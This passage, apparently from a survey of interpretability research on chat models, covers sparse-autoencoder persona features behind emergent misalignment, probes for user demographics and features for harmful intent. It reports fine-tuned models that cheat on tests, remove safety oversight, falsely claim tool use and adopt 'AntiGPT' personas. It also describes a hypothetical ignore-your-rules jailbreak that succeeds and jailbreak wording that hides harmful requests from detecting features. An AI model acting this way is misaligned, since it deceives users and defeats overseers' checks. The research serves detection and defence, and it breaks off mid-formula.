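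The next three features involve sarcasm. Latent #89 fires on long passages of sarcastically bad advice, #31 on reports of sarcastic speech, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. In chats, all three respond strongly to instructions to be sarcastic.

The table shows how often the original model misbehaved when the researchers steered it with each feature. The last row gives the rate for a fine-tuned copy without steering.

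| | Misaligned overall | Recommends illegal acts | Gets facts wrong | Satirical or absurd answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | 57% | 54% | 0% | 1% |
| #89, sarcastic advice | 43% | 76% | 0% | 18% |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | 38% | 43% | 22% | 39% |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | 23% | 78% | 18% | 59% |
| Trained on subtly wrong health advice | 60% | 84% | 83% | 0% |

No single feature reproduces the fine-tuned model's behavior. Latent #10 nearly matches its overall misalignment but causes no factual errors, even though the health data trained the model to make them. The misaligned character therefore seems to be spread over several features, as the janitor Jamy was in Gemma. The mix of features also depends on the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice raises the sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice raises one for understatement.

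OpenAI reports that subtracting feature #10 almost completely removed misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code, but not in those fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

Wang and colleagues also tested why fine-tuning would raise #10, the feature for toxic characters. They steered the original model with #10 and measured how well it predicted the answers in the training sets. Steering improved its predictions on every set of wrong advice and worsened them on almost every set of correct advice. Because training rewards better prediction, fine-tuning on wrong advice directly favors raising #10, even if the data contain nothing toxic.

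### Detecting and reversing misalignment

The rise in feature #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. Its average activation over a single message was usually enough to tell them apart. But all the copies came from the same model and the data came from similar procedures, so this doesn't show that the same threshold would work for other models or data.

Other experiments suggest that #10 can rise with less bad data than it takes to produce bad behaviour. They compared separate copies of the model, each fine-tuned on a different mixture of good and bad data. #10 rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Clear misalignment appeared only at about 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This gap may partly reflect how the feature and the misalignment are measured, because a feature's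 average can move by any small amount, whereas the score stays at zero until an answer is bad enough for the judge to count it.

A copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored 0% on the 44 messages, but feature #10 was more active in it than in a copy trained on honest solutions. The cheating copy removed safety oversight in 46% of scenarios designed to elicit this, compared with 23% for the honest copy. It was also more likely to falsely claim to have used tools it didn't have, but steering with #10 didn't produce these false claims. A rise in #10 can therefore be a sign that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show which bad behaviours the model has learned.

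Feature #10 also doesn't explain some misaligned answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code and answers written by people, misalignment appeared only as the model became incoherent, and #10 was hardly active. They think this is a different effect.

Re-alignment took very little data. Training the insecure-code copy on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%, although feature #10 stayed above its original level. Some other bad behaviours, measured with a broader set of prompts, subsided more slowly and hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 training steps.

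### Features that fall, and features that matter

The original search covered only features whose activation rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examines the 1,000 whose activation fell most. Several are features for answering questions or giving practical advice, and raising their activation re-aligns the misaligned copies.

The feature that fell most, latent #−1, was also the most effective. Steering it up brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned copies. In web text it fires on instructional explanations. In chats it is strongest at the last token of the marker that opens the Assistant's message, where it is the most active feature in the SAE. It is also weakly active on many tokens of the Assistant's reply. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

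This adds to the original account, because fine-tuning suppresses the Assistant as well as strengthening toxic characters. Steering the toxic and sarcastic features can both cause and reduce misalignment, whereas raising many of the assistant features reduces it but lowering them does little to cause it. OpenAI describes the assistant features as protective. The difference in steering effects may arise partly because the researchers selected the toxic features for causing misalignment and the assistant features for reducing it.

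#−1 combines the two activity patterns seen in Gemma's immersive features. It peaks strongly just before the reply, like feature 4360, and stays active during the reply, like feature 133. Its activity during the reply is weak, so most of the information that the Assistant is speaking could still be stored at the boundary.

A second follow-up deals with a weakness in model diffing, which is that the features that rise most needn't be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each feature contributed to particular answers. They need only one model, which they sample until it has given both an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt. For each answer, they compute

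$$\delta_i^{(t)} = -\left(\mathbf{g}^{(t)}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\right)\left(\left(\mathbf{x}^{(t)}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\right)\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\right).$$

The gradient $\mathbf{g}^{(t)}$ describes how the loss on the answer changes with the activation, where a lower loss means a more probable answer. The average activation over many prompts is $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. Suppose moving one unit along a feature's direction lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation is 3 units above average along that direction. The attribution is then $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$, roughly how much the loss would rise if the activation returned to average.

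The method averages $\delta_i^{(t)}$ over the prompt's tokens for each answer, then subtracts the aligned answer's average from the misaligned answer's. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt's tokens are identical and only the gradients differ. The method therefore favours features that are already active before the answer begins and that make the misaligned answer more likely.

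Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied attribution to 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could increase or decrease misalignment when steered than the top 100 by rise in activation. The same feature ranked first here and in a separate study of a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53 percentage points and undesirable validation by 40. It activates on heated political argument, and the researchers call it "provocative".

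### Replications in open models

Similar features appear in much smaller models. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice. They trained SAEs for the chat models on a mixture of documents and chats. They read only the activation at the last token before the reply, found the 200 features whose directions best matched the average change in that activation, and selected ten per model by hand.

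Llama had a feature for jailbreaks that ask the model to be evil, and others for psychological manipulation, fraud and doing the opposite of what is normal. Qwen had features for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains. Removing the ten features at a single layer substantially reduced misalignment in both models but didn't eliminate it. In a quick check with three training runs per model, all ten of Llama's features were among the top 200 in every run. Five of Qwen's were in the top 200 in all three runs, and nine were in at least two.

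Many of the features also rose after training on *good* medical advice, though less than after bad advice. Arditi and Chen suggest, with little confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and that any fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression. A rise measured against the original model may therefore partly reflect a general effect of fine-tuning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared copies of a model that became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice with copies fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject. They studied four open models, with three subjects for each. The bad-advice copies gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the good-advice copies at most 0.42% of the time. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active in the bad-advice copies,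 while those for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's identity were less active.

Most of the 200 features that rose most had no obvious connection with misalignment. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 candidates per model from the feature descriptions, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered. Random features from the same top 200 almost never did. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" character. Steering with it raised misalignment to 62%, while fine-tuning that model produced at most 35%. Yet the feature ranked only between 87th and 120th by rise. Like OpenAI's work on attribution, this shows that the size of a feature's rise is a poor predictor of its effect.

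The features that caused misalignment did not always reverse it. Subtracting the 62% feature reduced misalignment from 35% to 5% in the medical copy of Gemma 3, but only from 25% to 16% in the legal copy. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to re-align their models across subjects.

### Which documents activate the features

Under the persona explanation, models learn these characters from pre-training text. To look for such text, Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents by their average activation of each of 23 features that cause misalignment. The models' own training data aren't public, so the documents came from an open collection that is probably similar.

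Many of the top documents were about villains, domination and coercive control, often from blogs, opinion pieces and fan sites. The documents for sarcasm features covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone. This shows what activates the features, but not that the models learned them from such documents. Researchers would have to add or remove the documents during pre-training to establish that.

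Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its features. The targeted feature rose in 21 of 23 cases, but the models tended to produce something like web text instead of answering questions. For three features, the researchers also turned documents into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human author's content and tone. The most misaligned model trained on these pairs reached 4.6% misalignment and was incoherent 32% of the time.

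When GPT-4o-mini wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, misalignment reached about 10% with much less incoherence. Under the same training settings, pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% misalignment in Gemma 3, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the selected documents. So the content matters, and so does either the form of the answers or the way a language model words them, though the experiment can't separate the effects of form and wording.

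Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant role instead of creating a new one. This fits their results well. A story about a villain strengthens the villain features, but it doesn't teach the model that the villain is answering the user.

### A character or a kind of writing?

Feature #10 could simply represent toxic writing, in which case calling it a "persona" adds nothing. The contrastive test for "evil" with turn-averaged SAEs is open to the same objection.

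Several findings support the sceptic. The words that #10's direction most promotes include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". The provocative feature affects misalignment at least as strongly, yet it responds to political argument, which needn't involve a character. Another of OpenAI's top ten features activates on scathing reviews. The fine-tuning on raw web documents also shows that a feature's activation can rise when a model learns to produce a certain kind of text without becoming a misaligned assistant.

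The best evidence that feature #10 represents a character comes from jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 jailbreak prompts and had a model identify those that describe a transgressive persona for the assistant to adopt. Other jailbreaks may ask for the same harmful material under a pretext such as historical research. The feature's peak activation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.93. However, a prompt that describes a wicked persona in detail probably also contains more wicked language, and a longer prompt gives the feature more chances to reach a high peak.

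Models that write out their reasoning before answering also provide some evidence. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes described itself in its reasoning as a different character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". It did this in a small percentage of cases, but more often than the original model or copies rewarded for good advice.

Arditi and Chen's measurements rule out the simplest version of the sceptic's argument, that the features are higher in the misaligned copy of a model because of toxic text in the context. Both copies received the same ordinary medical question, and the features were measured before either copy began its reply. But the features might represent a plan to write something toxic, which isn't quite the same as a toxic character. One Llama feature activates on the quotation mark that opens a discriminatory remark, which looks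 more like preparation for particular words than a character trait.

A better test would separate rude language from malicious intent. In the tenancy chat, the gruff sailor could swear at the user while giving her honest advice about her deposit, and a courteous letting agent could lie to her to keep it. Feature #10 should be more active for the sailor if it represents toxic language, and for the agent if it represents a malicious character. The sarcastic features would probably follow the language, since sarcasm is largely a way of speaking. #10 is harder to predict, because the fan-fiction passage suggests that it responds to scheming as well as abuse.

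### Carried through the chat or raised by the weights?

If #10 is high at the tenth turn, that could be because the model adopted a toxic persona earlier and kept it. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have changed the weights so that the feature is higher on any prompt, including the first. The studies differ in where they read the features:

| Study | What it compares | Tokens it reads |
|---|---|---|
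| Wang and colleagues | A fine-tuned model and the original | All tokens of a user message and, optionally, one reply |
| Arditi and Chen | A fine-tuned model and the original | The last token before the reply |
| Vetter and colleagues | Copies trained on bad and good advice | All tokens of the prompt except the system message |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Two answers from one model | All tokens of the prompt |

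All of these measurements come from single exchanges. One OpenAI test message begins by referring to a conversation from the day before, but that conversation never took place. The models therefore had no earlier turns to draw on, so the rise in feature activation must come from the changed weights.

The features are more active on some prompts than on others. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned copies from aligned ones more accurately on prompts chosen to elicit misalignment than on ordinary instructions. The weights seem to make the toxic persona easier to activate, and the prompt seems to affect how strongly it activates.

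The steering experiments don't show whether the signal persists on its own either, because the researchers add the direction at every token. The strongest hint of persistence comes from the web documents. Many of OpenAI's ten features seem to represent something shared by a long passage, and they often fire on individual tokens with no obvious connection to it. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure how long the features stay active.

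A change in the weights from fine-tuning could also be mistaken for a feature persisting through a long chat. The invented "hospital work" feature had a persistence ratio of 0.25 after 64 tokens, when its projection had fallen from 10 to 4 against an average of 2. If fine-tuning adds 3 to the projection at every token, the ratio is still $(7-5)/(13-5) = 0.25$ when measured against the fine-tuned model's average of 5. Measured against the original model's average of 2, the ratio is $(7-2)/(13-2) = 0.45$, and it never falls below $3/11$, or 0.27, however long ago the feature fired. The baseline therefore has to be the fine-tuned model's average.

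An experimenter could test whether the persona lasts across a chat without looking inside the model. The copy fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time. If the persona appeared independently in each reply at that rate, only $0.823^5$, or 38%, of five-reply chats would contain no misaligned answer. If the model took on one persona at the start and kept it, 82% would contain none. A result near 82% would show that the persona lasts, although this could happen because the model rereads its own earlier answers.

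One could test whether the model also stores the persona internally by having a misaligned copy process ten harmless turns, then passing its keys and values to the original model, which has the same architecture. The original model would write the eleventh reply twice, once using those keys and values and once after processing the same ten turns itself. If #10 were higher with the misaligned copy's keys and values, the copy would have left behind a state that affects later replies. If there were no difference, the persona would probably depend on using the fine-tuned weights for each reply.

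## What the model represents about the user

In the sample chat, the user mentions a night shift on a ward and a rent increase. She doesn't give her age, income or education, but a model could guess all three, and its guesses could affect its advice about deposits and vans. A feature representing one of these guesses would have to stay active as the subject changes, like a persona feature. An influential attempt to expose such guesses used probes rather than SAE features, but the main doubt about it also applies to SAE features.

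### A dashboard built on probes

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displays how a chatbot appears to represent its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot was Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The display updates during the chat, and users can change an estimate to see how the answers change. The team also studied people's reactions to the dashboard and their concerns about it.

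The estimates come from linear probes. To get labelled chats, the team had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute, which produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. There are two kinds of probe. For a *reading* probe, the researchers add an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and classify the activations there. A *control* probe uses the activations at the end of the user's own message. It supplies the direction for steering,

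$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + N\,\mathbf{w}_c ,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_c$ is the probe's weights for the target class, such as "high income", and $N$ sets the strength. The researchers add this at several layers.

The unfinished sentence limits what a reading probe can show about persistence, because it prompts the model for the user's age. The model can retrieve that information from the relevant part of the chat at that moment, much as Tang and colleagues' models collected information about a box only once the text prompted for it. A steady estimate on the dashboard could therefore come from the model inferring the age again after every message, with no "age" signal in between.

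### What the words alone reveal

The reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but this is weaker evidence that the model represents its users if the text alone can explain that accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how much the text could explain by using a linear classifier, with no language model, on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters from the same synthetic chats.

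| Attribute | Guessing the commonest class | Wording only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe scores within the wording classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the classifier. The classifier scores almost the same (91% to 98%) when given only the user's turns, so the clues are in what the simulated users write.

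A model playing a seventy-year-old user may well mention grandchildren. The word "grandchildren" affects the activations even if the model being probed doesn't infer the user's age. A probe trained on such chats can learn to detect the word, and its accuracy would be the same whether or not the model had inferred the age.

Garg expresses this as the share of the available gap that a probe recovers:

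$$U = \frac{A_{\mathrm{probe}} - A_{\mathrm{words}}}{A_{\mathrm{max}} - A_{\mathrm{words}}} .$$

$A$ is accuracy, and $A_{\mathrm{max}}$ is the best accuracy that the full input allows, here set to 1. For gender, the rounded figures give $(0.94-0.92)/(1-0.92) = 0.25$. For education, the share is negative. But the denominator is only 2 to 8 percentage points, so a one-point change in a probe's accuracy changes $U$ by 0.12 to 0.5. Garg therefore concludes that these data neither establish a user model nor rule one out.

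The wording classifier may rely partly on the style of the model that wrote the chats. When it was trained on GPT-3.5's chats and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. For gender, style isn't needed to explain the drop, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's own chats reached only 77%, about the same as the 76% it got after training on GPT-3.5's. Llama-2-Chat's chats seem to contain fewer clues to gender. A reading probe's score on those chats alone would be more informative than the published one, because the probe could outscore the wording classifier by up to 23 points.

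The same method supports some other claims based on probes. Probes trained to recognise true statements about the sizes of numbers also identified correct Spanish translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier based on wording and given the same training performed at chance. An equivalent test for users would train a probe on chats that reveal income through jobs, then test it on chats that reveal income through holidays.

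### Does steering answer the objection?

The objection about wording doesn't apply directly to steering. If adding a "low income" direction makes the model suggest borrowing a van instead of hiring one, the direction affects the advice, regardless of why the probe was accurate.

But two explanations fit that result. Adding the direction may make the model represent the user as poor and tailor its advice accordingly. Or the direction may encode the vocabulary of the chats used to train the probe, so adding it makes words about saving money more likely.

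Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used the same steering method with their own probes and saw something like the second effect at high strengths. As they raised the steering strength $N$, the answers mentioned the user's demographic group more and more, until they were malformed and consisted only of the group's name. Such answers are hard to describe as tailored advice, but the results at lower strengths don't show which explanation is right.

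A question about somebody else might show whether a direction represents the user's income or only thrifty vocabulary. Suppose a tenant asks how her wealthy aunt should move a piano. Steering toward a low user income should leave the advice unchanged, while steering toward thrifty vocabulary should make the model suggest cheaper options for the aunt too. The case for a user model would also be much stronger if ablating the direction stopped the model from giving rich and poor users different advice.

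### Whether a stated identity lasts

Another weakness of the synthetic chats behind the dashboard is that the simulated users mostly reveal their attributes through stereotypes, so one can't tell whether the model is responding to a user's attributes or to the topics such users supposedly talk about. Neplenbroek and colleagues set out to fix this.

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 chats from templates. In each chat, the user begins with an introduction that either states an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or gives no personal information. The user then asks for advice about a food, drink, hobby or character trait over six rounds. These items are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, like miso soup with Asian users or beer with men. The study covers age, gender, race and socioeconomic status in the chat models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

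The researchers measured the user representation after the introduction and after one, three and six further rounds. Each time, they inserted the dashboard's unfinished sentence, then removed it before the chat continued. They trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for "no information". They also checked which group the model ranked as the most likely completion of the sentence.

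When conversations stayed on neutral topics, the models mostly retained the user's stated identity. After six rounds, each model's most likely completion was the correct socioeconomic group in at least 99% of chats and the correct age group in about 90%. These completions were least accurate for gender, at 69% in Gemma. Llama's probes stayed above 90% for every attribute throughout.

OLMo is the exception. The accuracy of its age probe fell to 67% by the end, while its completions remained about 90% correct. The information was evidently still available, but the probe decoded it less accurately. Lampinen and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which a direction for truth reversed during a conversation. A probe trained on the first message may therefore be inaccurate on the seventh, and so could a threshold on one SAE feature.

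The probes for Llama and Gemma also made errors in neutral chats with no stated age, where they drifted towards classifying the user as a child.

Retention over six rounds isn't evidence that a feature stays active throughout, because the inserted sentence prompts the model to retrieve the attribute. The researchers also averaged the probes' accuracy over the last five layers, where the model is about to produce its answer. To check whether the model restates the attribute, they would have to read the activations during the questions about bread, without adding a sentence about the user.

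### When stereotypes override what the user said

Stereotyped topics changed the probes' classifications even when users had stated nothing about themselves. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. The corresponding figures for Llama were 24.6% and zero.

This partly answers Garg's objection, because the probes learned only from introductions. A word count trained on "I am Asian" would not connect miso soup with that label, so the connection must come from associations the model has learned. However, the model could be associating the soup with Asia without representing the user as Asian. The models' own replies are also part of the chat, and a reply that recommends other Asian dishes would contain the word "Asian", which the probe learned from. Having the user ask about her flatmate's favourite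 food would help separate the topic from the user.

In the hardest chats, the user states one identity and then brings up topics stereotypically associated with another. Gemma's probe often predicted the identity associated with the topics. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, it predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of chats and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe mostly predicted the stated identity, but for gender it was still wrong up to 38.6% of the time.

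A listener who weighed the evidence sensibly wouldn't do this. Suppose each topic is twice as likely to come from a woman as from a man. Six such topics multiply the odds that the user is a woman by $2^6 = 64$. If 999 in 1,000 people who introduce themselves as men are telling the truth, the odds are still about 16 to 1 in favour of a man. Either Gemma gives the introduction far too little weight, or the probe is measuring how "feminine" the recent text is.

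The models' behaviour changed less than the probes' predictions did. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked direct questions ("What is my race?") and indirect ones that call for knowledge of the user, such as a request for books about people from the user's background. When the user hadn't stated a group, the models named the stereotyped one in at most 2% of direct answers. In the conflicting chats, only Gemma's indirect answers consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender, by 8 to 26 percentage points. Many indirect answers don't mention any group, so counting mentions could miss subtler effects on the advice.

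Steering partly fixed the problem. Pushing the activations towards the stated group made that group the most likely completion in more than 77% of the conflicting chats, and in all of them for many groups. For users who had stated nothing, pushing towards "no information" was meant to make the model neutral, but it generally made indirect answers mention the stereotyped group more often. This may be because the "no information" direction represents a bland opening message, which is what that class contained in training, rather than uncertainty about the user.

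### Checking the readout against behaviour

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a project of the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the model's *revealed belief* about a user as the target for probes, rather than the user's true age or gender, because the model may be wrong about those. To measure this belief, they add a request whose answer depends on the attribute, sample several answers, and have another model judge what the answers presuppose about the user. For gender, for example, they ask Llama to write the fact box of a Wikipedia biography about the user.

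The choice of request can bias the result. When the researchers asked Llama for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the chat had been about. For real conversations, they found two usable requests for gender in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the biography box and an obituary. They found none that avoided heavy bias in the 70-billion-parameter version.

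Choi and colleagues use a *decoder*, a copy of the language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. It receives the activations from a user's message along with a question such as "What does the model believe is the user's gender?" They tested it on PRISM, a collection of real chats with users who also filled in a survey about themselves. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. When asked outright, the model gave the user's actual gender 56% of the time. A linear probe trained on the users' actual gender predicted the revealed belief less well than the decoder did.

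The decoder shares some of the model's mistakes, as it should if it reads out the model's beliefs. But it could also share them without finding any belief in the activations. It receives activations from every token in the message, so it could recover the words and guess from them. Because it started as a copy of the model, it could make the same guess with the same prejudices. This explanation is harder to rule out here than with a linear probe, because the decoder can infer far more from words.

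Choi and colleagues therefore also tested whether changing the readout changes the model's behaviour. They altered the activations until the decoder output a different attribute, then put the altered activations back into the model. When the decoder used all layers, the model's answers usually changed to match. When it used only the middle layer, its output changed just as readily, but the model's answers changed much less. A decoder can thus read an attribute accurately without giving much control over the model's answers. The middle-layer decoder may rely on something the model doesn't use, or later tokens may still get the original information from earlier layers.

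Another intervention comes close to the test for a stored persona, which requires changing the model's activations while keeping the text fixed. In one example, the user writes that she can't start her day without kimchi stew, then asks for the biography box. The researchers had found small sets of neurons (individual units in the model's layers) that strongly influenced its conclusions about a user's country: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They raised the activations of these neurons only on the tokens where the user describes herself, not on the request or the reply. Raising the France neurons' activations made the model more likely to give France as her country, and the decoder's prediction also shifted toward France.

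The words hadn't changed, so the reply must have depended on the altered activations at earlier tokens. This is consistent with the model fetching the country from those tokens. But the neurons may instead have changed how later layers represented the food, and the model may have inferred the country from the food only when it replied. The distance is also short, from one sentence to the next within a single message. At the top of the range, the researchers set each neuron to 90% of a value that only about one token in ten million exceeds.

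### Sparse features for user attributes

Transluce's next project, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), is much closer to SAEs because it puts sparse features between the model and the decoder. An encoder describes each token's activation in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 16 active features out of 32,768, and the decoder has to answer questions from those features alone. The encoder is built like an SAE's, but it is trained to help the decoder predict the text that follows instead of to rebuild the activation. The researchers also trained ordinary SAEs on the same web text for comparison.

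One of their tests measures whether a single feature can represent a user attribute. Each example pairs a system message that reveals an attribute, such as marital status, with a user message whose answer depends on it. For each attribute, the researchers set up a two-way choice, fitted a simple threshold to every feature in the dictionary and reported the accuracy of the best feature. This accuracy was one of two measures they used to compare dictionaries. The new encoder did better than ordinary SAEs when trained on fewer than 36 million tokens, but SAEs with 50 active features per token overtook it with more training.

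Choosing the best of 32,768 features can make a dictionary look better than it is. On a balanced test of 100 examples, useless features score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of them, if chosen by its score on those same examples, would reach about 70% by chance. Larger tests shrink this effect. A more basic limitation is that these system messages reveal the attribute in words, so a classifier that used their word counts would probably do very well too.

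Huang and colleagues also trained the decoder to answer multiple-choice questions about 78 attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. The decoder received features only from the user's message, but the words that revealed the attribute were in the earlier system message. When the new encoder had at least 36 million tokens of initial training, the decoder did about as well with its features as a decoder with access to the full activations. It performed poorly with features from their best ordinary SAE.

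This result seems to count against using ordinary SAE features to find user attributes, but the same SAE did well on a different task. When the researchers added a direction for a concept such as oceans or denim to the activations, the ordinary SAE's best-matching features were directly relevant to the concept more often than the new encoder's. So its features aren't poor in general. The SAE may have lost the user attributes in particular, or the decoder may have failed to learn how to read them. The training text may also be a cause, because the SAEs were trained on the middle 16 tokens of 48-token web passages and so had no examples from deep in a conversation.

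Some of the new encoder's features do suggest that information about the user spreads to later tokens. In one example, the system message notes that the user is a woman, and she then asks what might help with brain fog. Her question doesn't mention gender, but one of the features active there is for words like "her", "girl" and "she", so the model must have carried the information over from the system message. This is close to restating the information, but the question comes only one message later, and the example was chosen for illustration.

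In another example, the system message describes the user as genetically male, and the relevant features include one for the name "Jeff" and one for the name "Luis". Neither feature's description mentions the user, so someone looking for a "male user" feature would probably miss both. Perhaps each adds slightly to the model's representation of the user as male, as features for hard work and a Southern accent each contributed to the janitor Jamy.

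All of these messages reveal the attribute somewhere in the context, but fine-tuning can put it in the weights instead. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to act on knowledge of the user's gender while denying that it had any. An experimenter could train two copies of a model, one to assume the user is a woman and the other to assume a man, and give both the same question about a deposit. Because the question is identical, a feature that differed between the copies couldn't be a response to the user's wording. As with the misaligned personas, this comparison wouldn't test persistence, which requires the model to learn the fact from the user and keep it.

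### Looking for what stays the same about a person

The methods so far start from a list of attributes. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes a method that doesn't need one. "Truesight" is a language model's ability to infer who wrote a text, or at least the writer's age, sex and nationality. The method is to run an SAE over many texts by one author on different topics and keep only the features that stay the same across them. These features should represent what the model has inferred about the author, even if nobody can name it. The proposal includes no experiment.

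Gwern suggests several uses for such a profile. One could hold its features active and ask the model where it comes from, on the theory that the answer would be the model's best guess about the author. One could also make the model predict one author's text while holding another author's profile active. The increase in prediction error, say 0.01 bits per character, would measure how much information about the author normally improves the model's predictions. Removing comments from the author's history would show which ones revealed the most about the author.

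For a conversation, the author is the user and the texts are her messages. The proposal borrows the idea of test–retest reliability from psychology, and a standard formula for it would suit this purpose. Let $\mu_{j,u}$ be the average strength of feature $j$ in messages from person $u$, and let $\sigma_j^2$ be its variance between messages from the same person. The reliability of one message is

$$r_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_u(\mu_{j,u})}{\mathrm{Var}_u(\mu_{j,u}) + \sigma_j^2},$$

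and the reliability of an average over $n$ messages is $n r_j / (1 + (n-1) r_j)$, provided the variation between messages is independent. A feature with $r_j = 0.1$ says little about the user after one message. After 10 messages the reliability is 0.53, and after 40 it is 0.82. A feature that flickers from message to message could therefore still identify something lasting about her.

This measure also helps exclude dense features that fire in everyone's texts, such as those for a token's position. Their reliability is near zero because people don't differ on them, whereas a rule that keeps every feature active in all of an author's texts would keep many of them.

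The messages would have to come from separate chats on different subjects. Within the sample chat, a feature for rented housing would be on in several of the user's messages and off in most other people's, so it would look like a trait of the user. Spelling and punctuation would be a problem even across chats. For someone who never uses capital letters, a "no capitals" feature would be highly reliable, but it may again be only a response to how the messages are written. To remove most such habits, an experimenter could have another model rewrite every message in the same plain style before measuring. The rewritten messages would keep the facts a user model ought to contain, such as the user's night shift on the ward.

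## Features for the user's intent

In the sample chat, the model has to infer from several messages that the user plans to move out. Most research on how models represent users' aims deals with harmful ones, because developers want to detect users who split a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps. A feature that tracked such an aim from turn to turn would help, but other things in a suspicious chat could also activate it.

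### Topic, wording, aim and readiness

Suppose the landlord changes the locks while the user's furniture is still in the flat, and she sends the model three messages.

| Message | Topic of break-ins | Attack wording | Her aim | The model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She asks how to open the door without a key | Yes | No | To fetch her own things | Refuses |
| She asks again and pastes in a prompt from the web that tells the model to ignore its rules | Yes | Yes | To fetch her own things | Complies |
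| She asks how many chairs fit in a small van | No | No | To fetch her own things | Complies |

A feature for the topic should fire on the first two messages, a feature for attack wording only on the second, and a feature for the model's readiness to comply on the last two. A feature for her aim should stay on throughout.

A burglar and a user with a harmless aim could send exactly the same messages, and the model would then have no way to tell them apart. So a feature can only track the aim that the model infers, which may be wrong.

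In long chats, it is easy to confuse the topic with the user's intent. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) warns that sustained technical discussion can produce activation patterns that resemble malicious planning. A probe for harmful intent might therefore wrongly flag a chemist who spends an hour discussing her own work.

A user's wording can also hide their aim. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selected SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B for countering jailbreaks. The top 25 all became weaker when jailbreak wording surrounded a harmful request, and only six fired on any of the jailbroken training examples. The request was still just as harmful, so a feature that seems to detect harmful aims may detect only plainly stated ones.

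A model's readiness to comply is separate from its representation of harm, so it can represent a request as harmful and still carry it out. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues on single prompts. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to comply, while at the marker that closes the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model refused. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for SAE refusal features at the point where the model commits to a response, because features at earlier tokens mostly reflect the input.

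### Tracing a reply back through fourteen turns

Der and colleagues studied a real 14-turn chat in which the model first refuses, then gradually gives in, and finally repeats itself. They used SAEs trained on the average activation over each turn to find which earlier features contributed to the repetition.

Their tool is a turn-level attribution graph. Each node is one feature in one turn at one layer, and each edge estimates how much one feature contributed to another at a later layer. The edge from feature $A$ to feature $B$ has the weight

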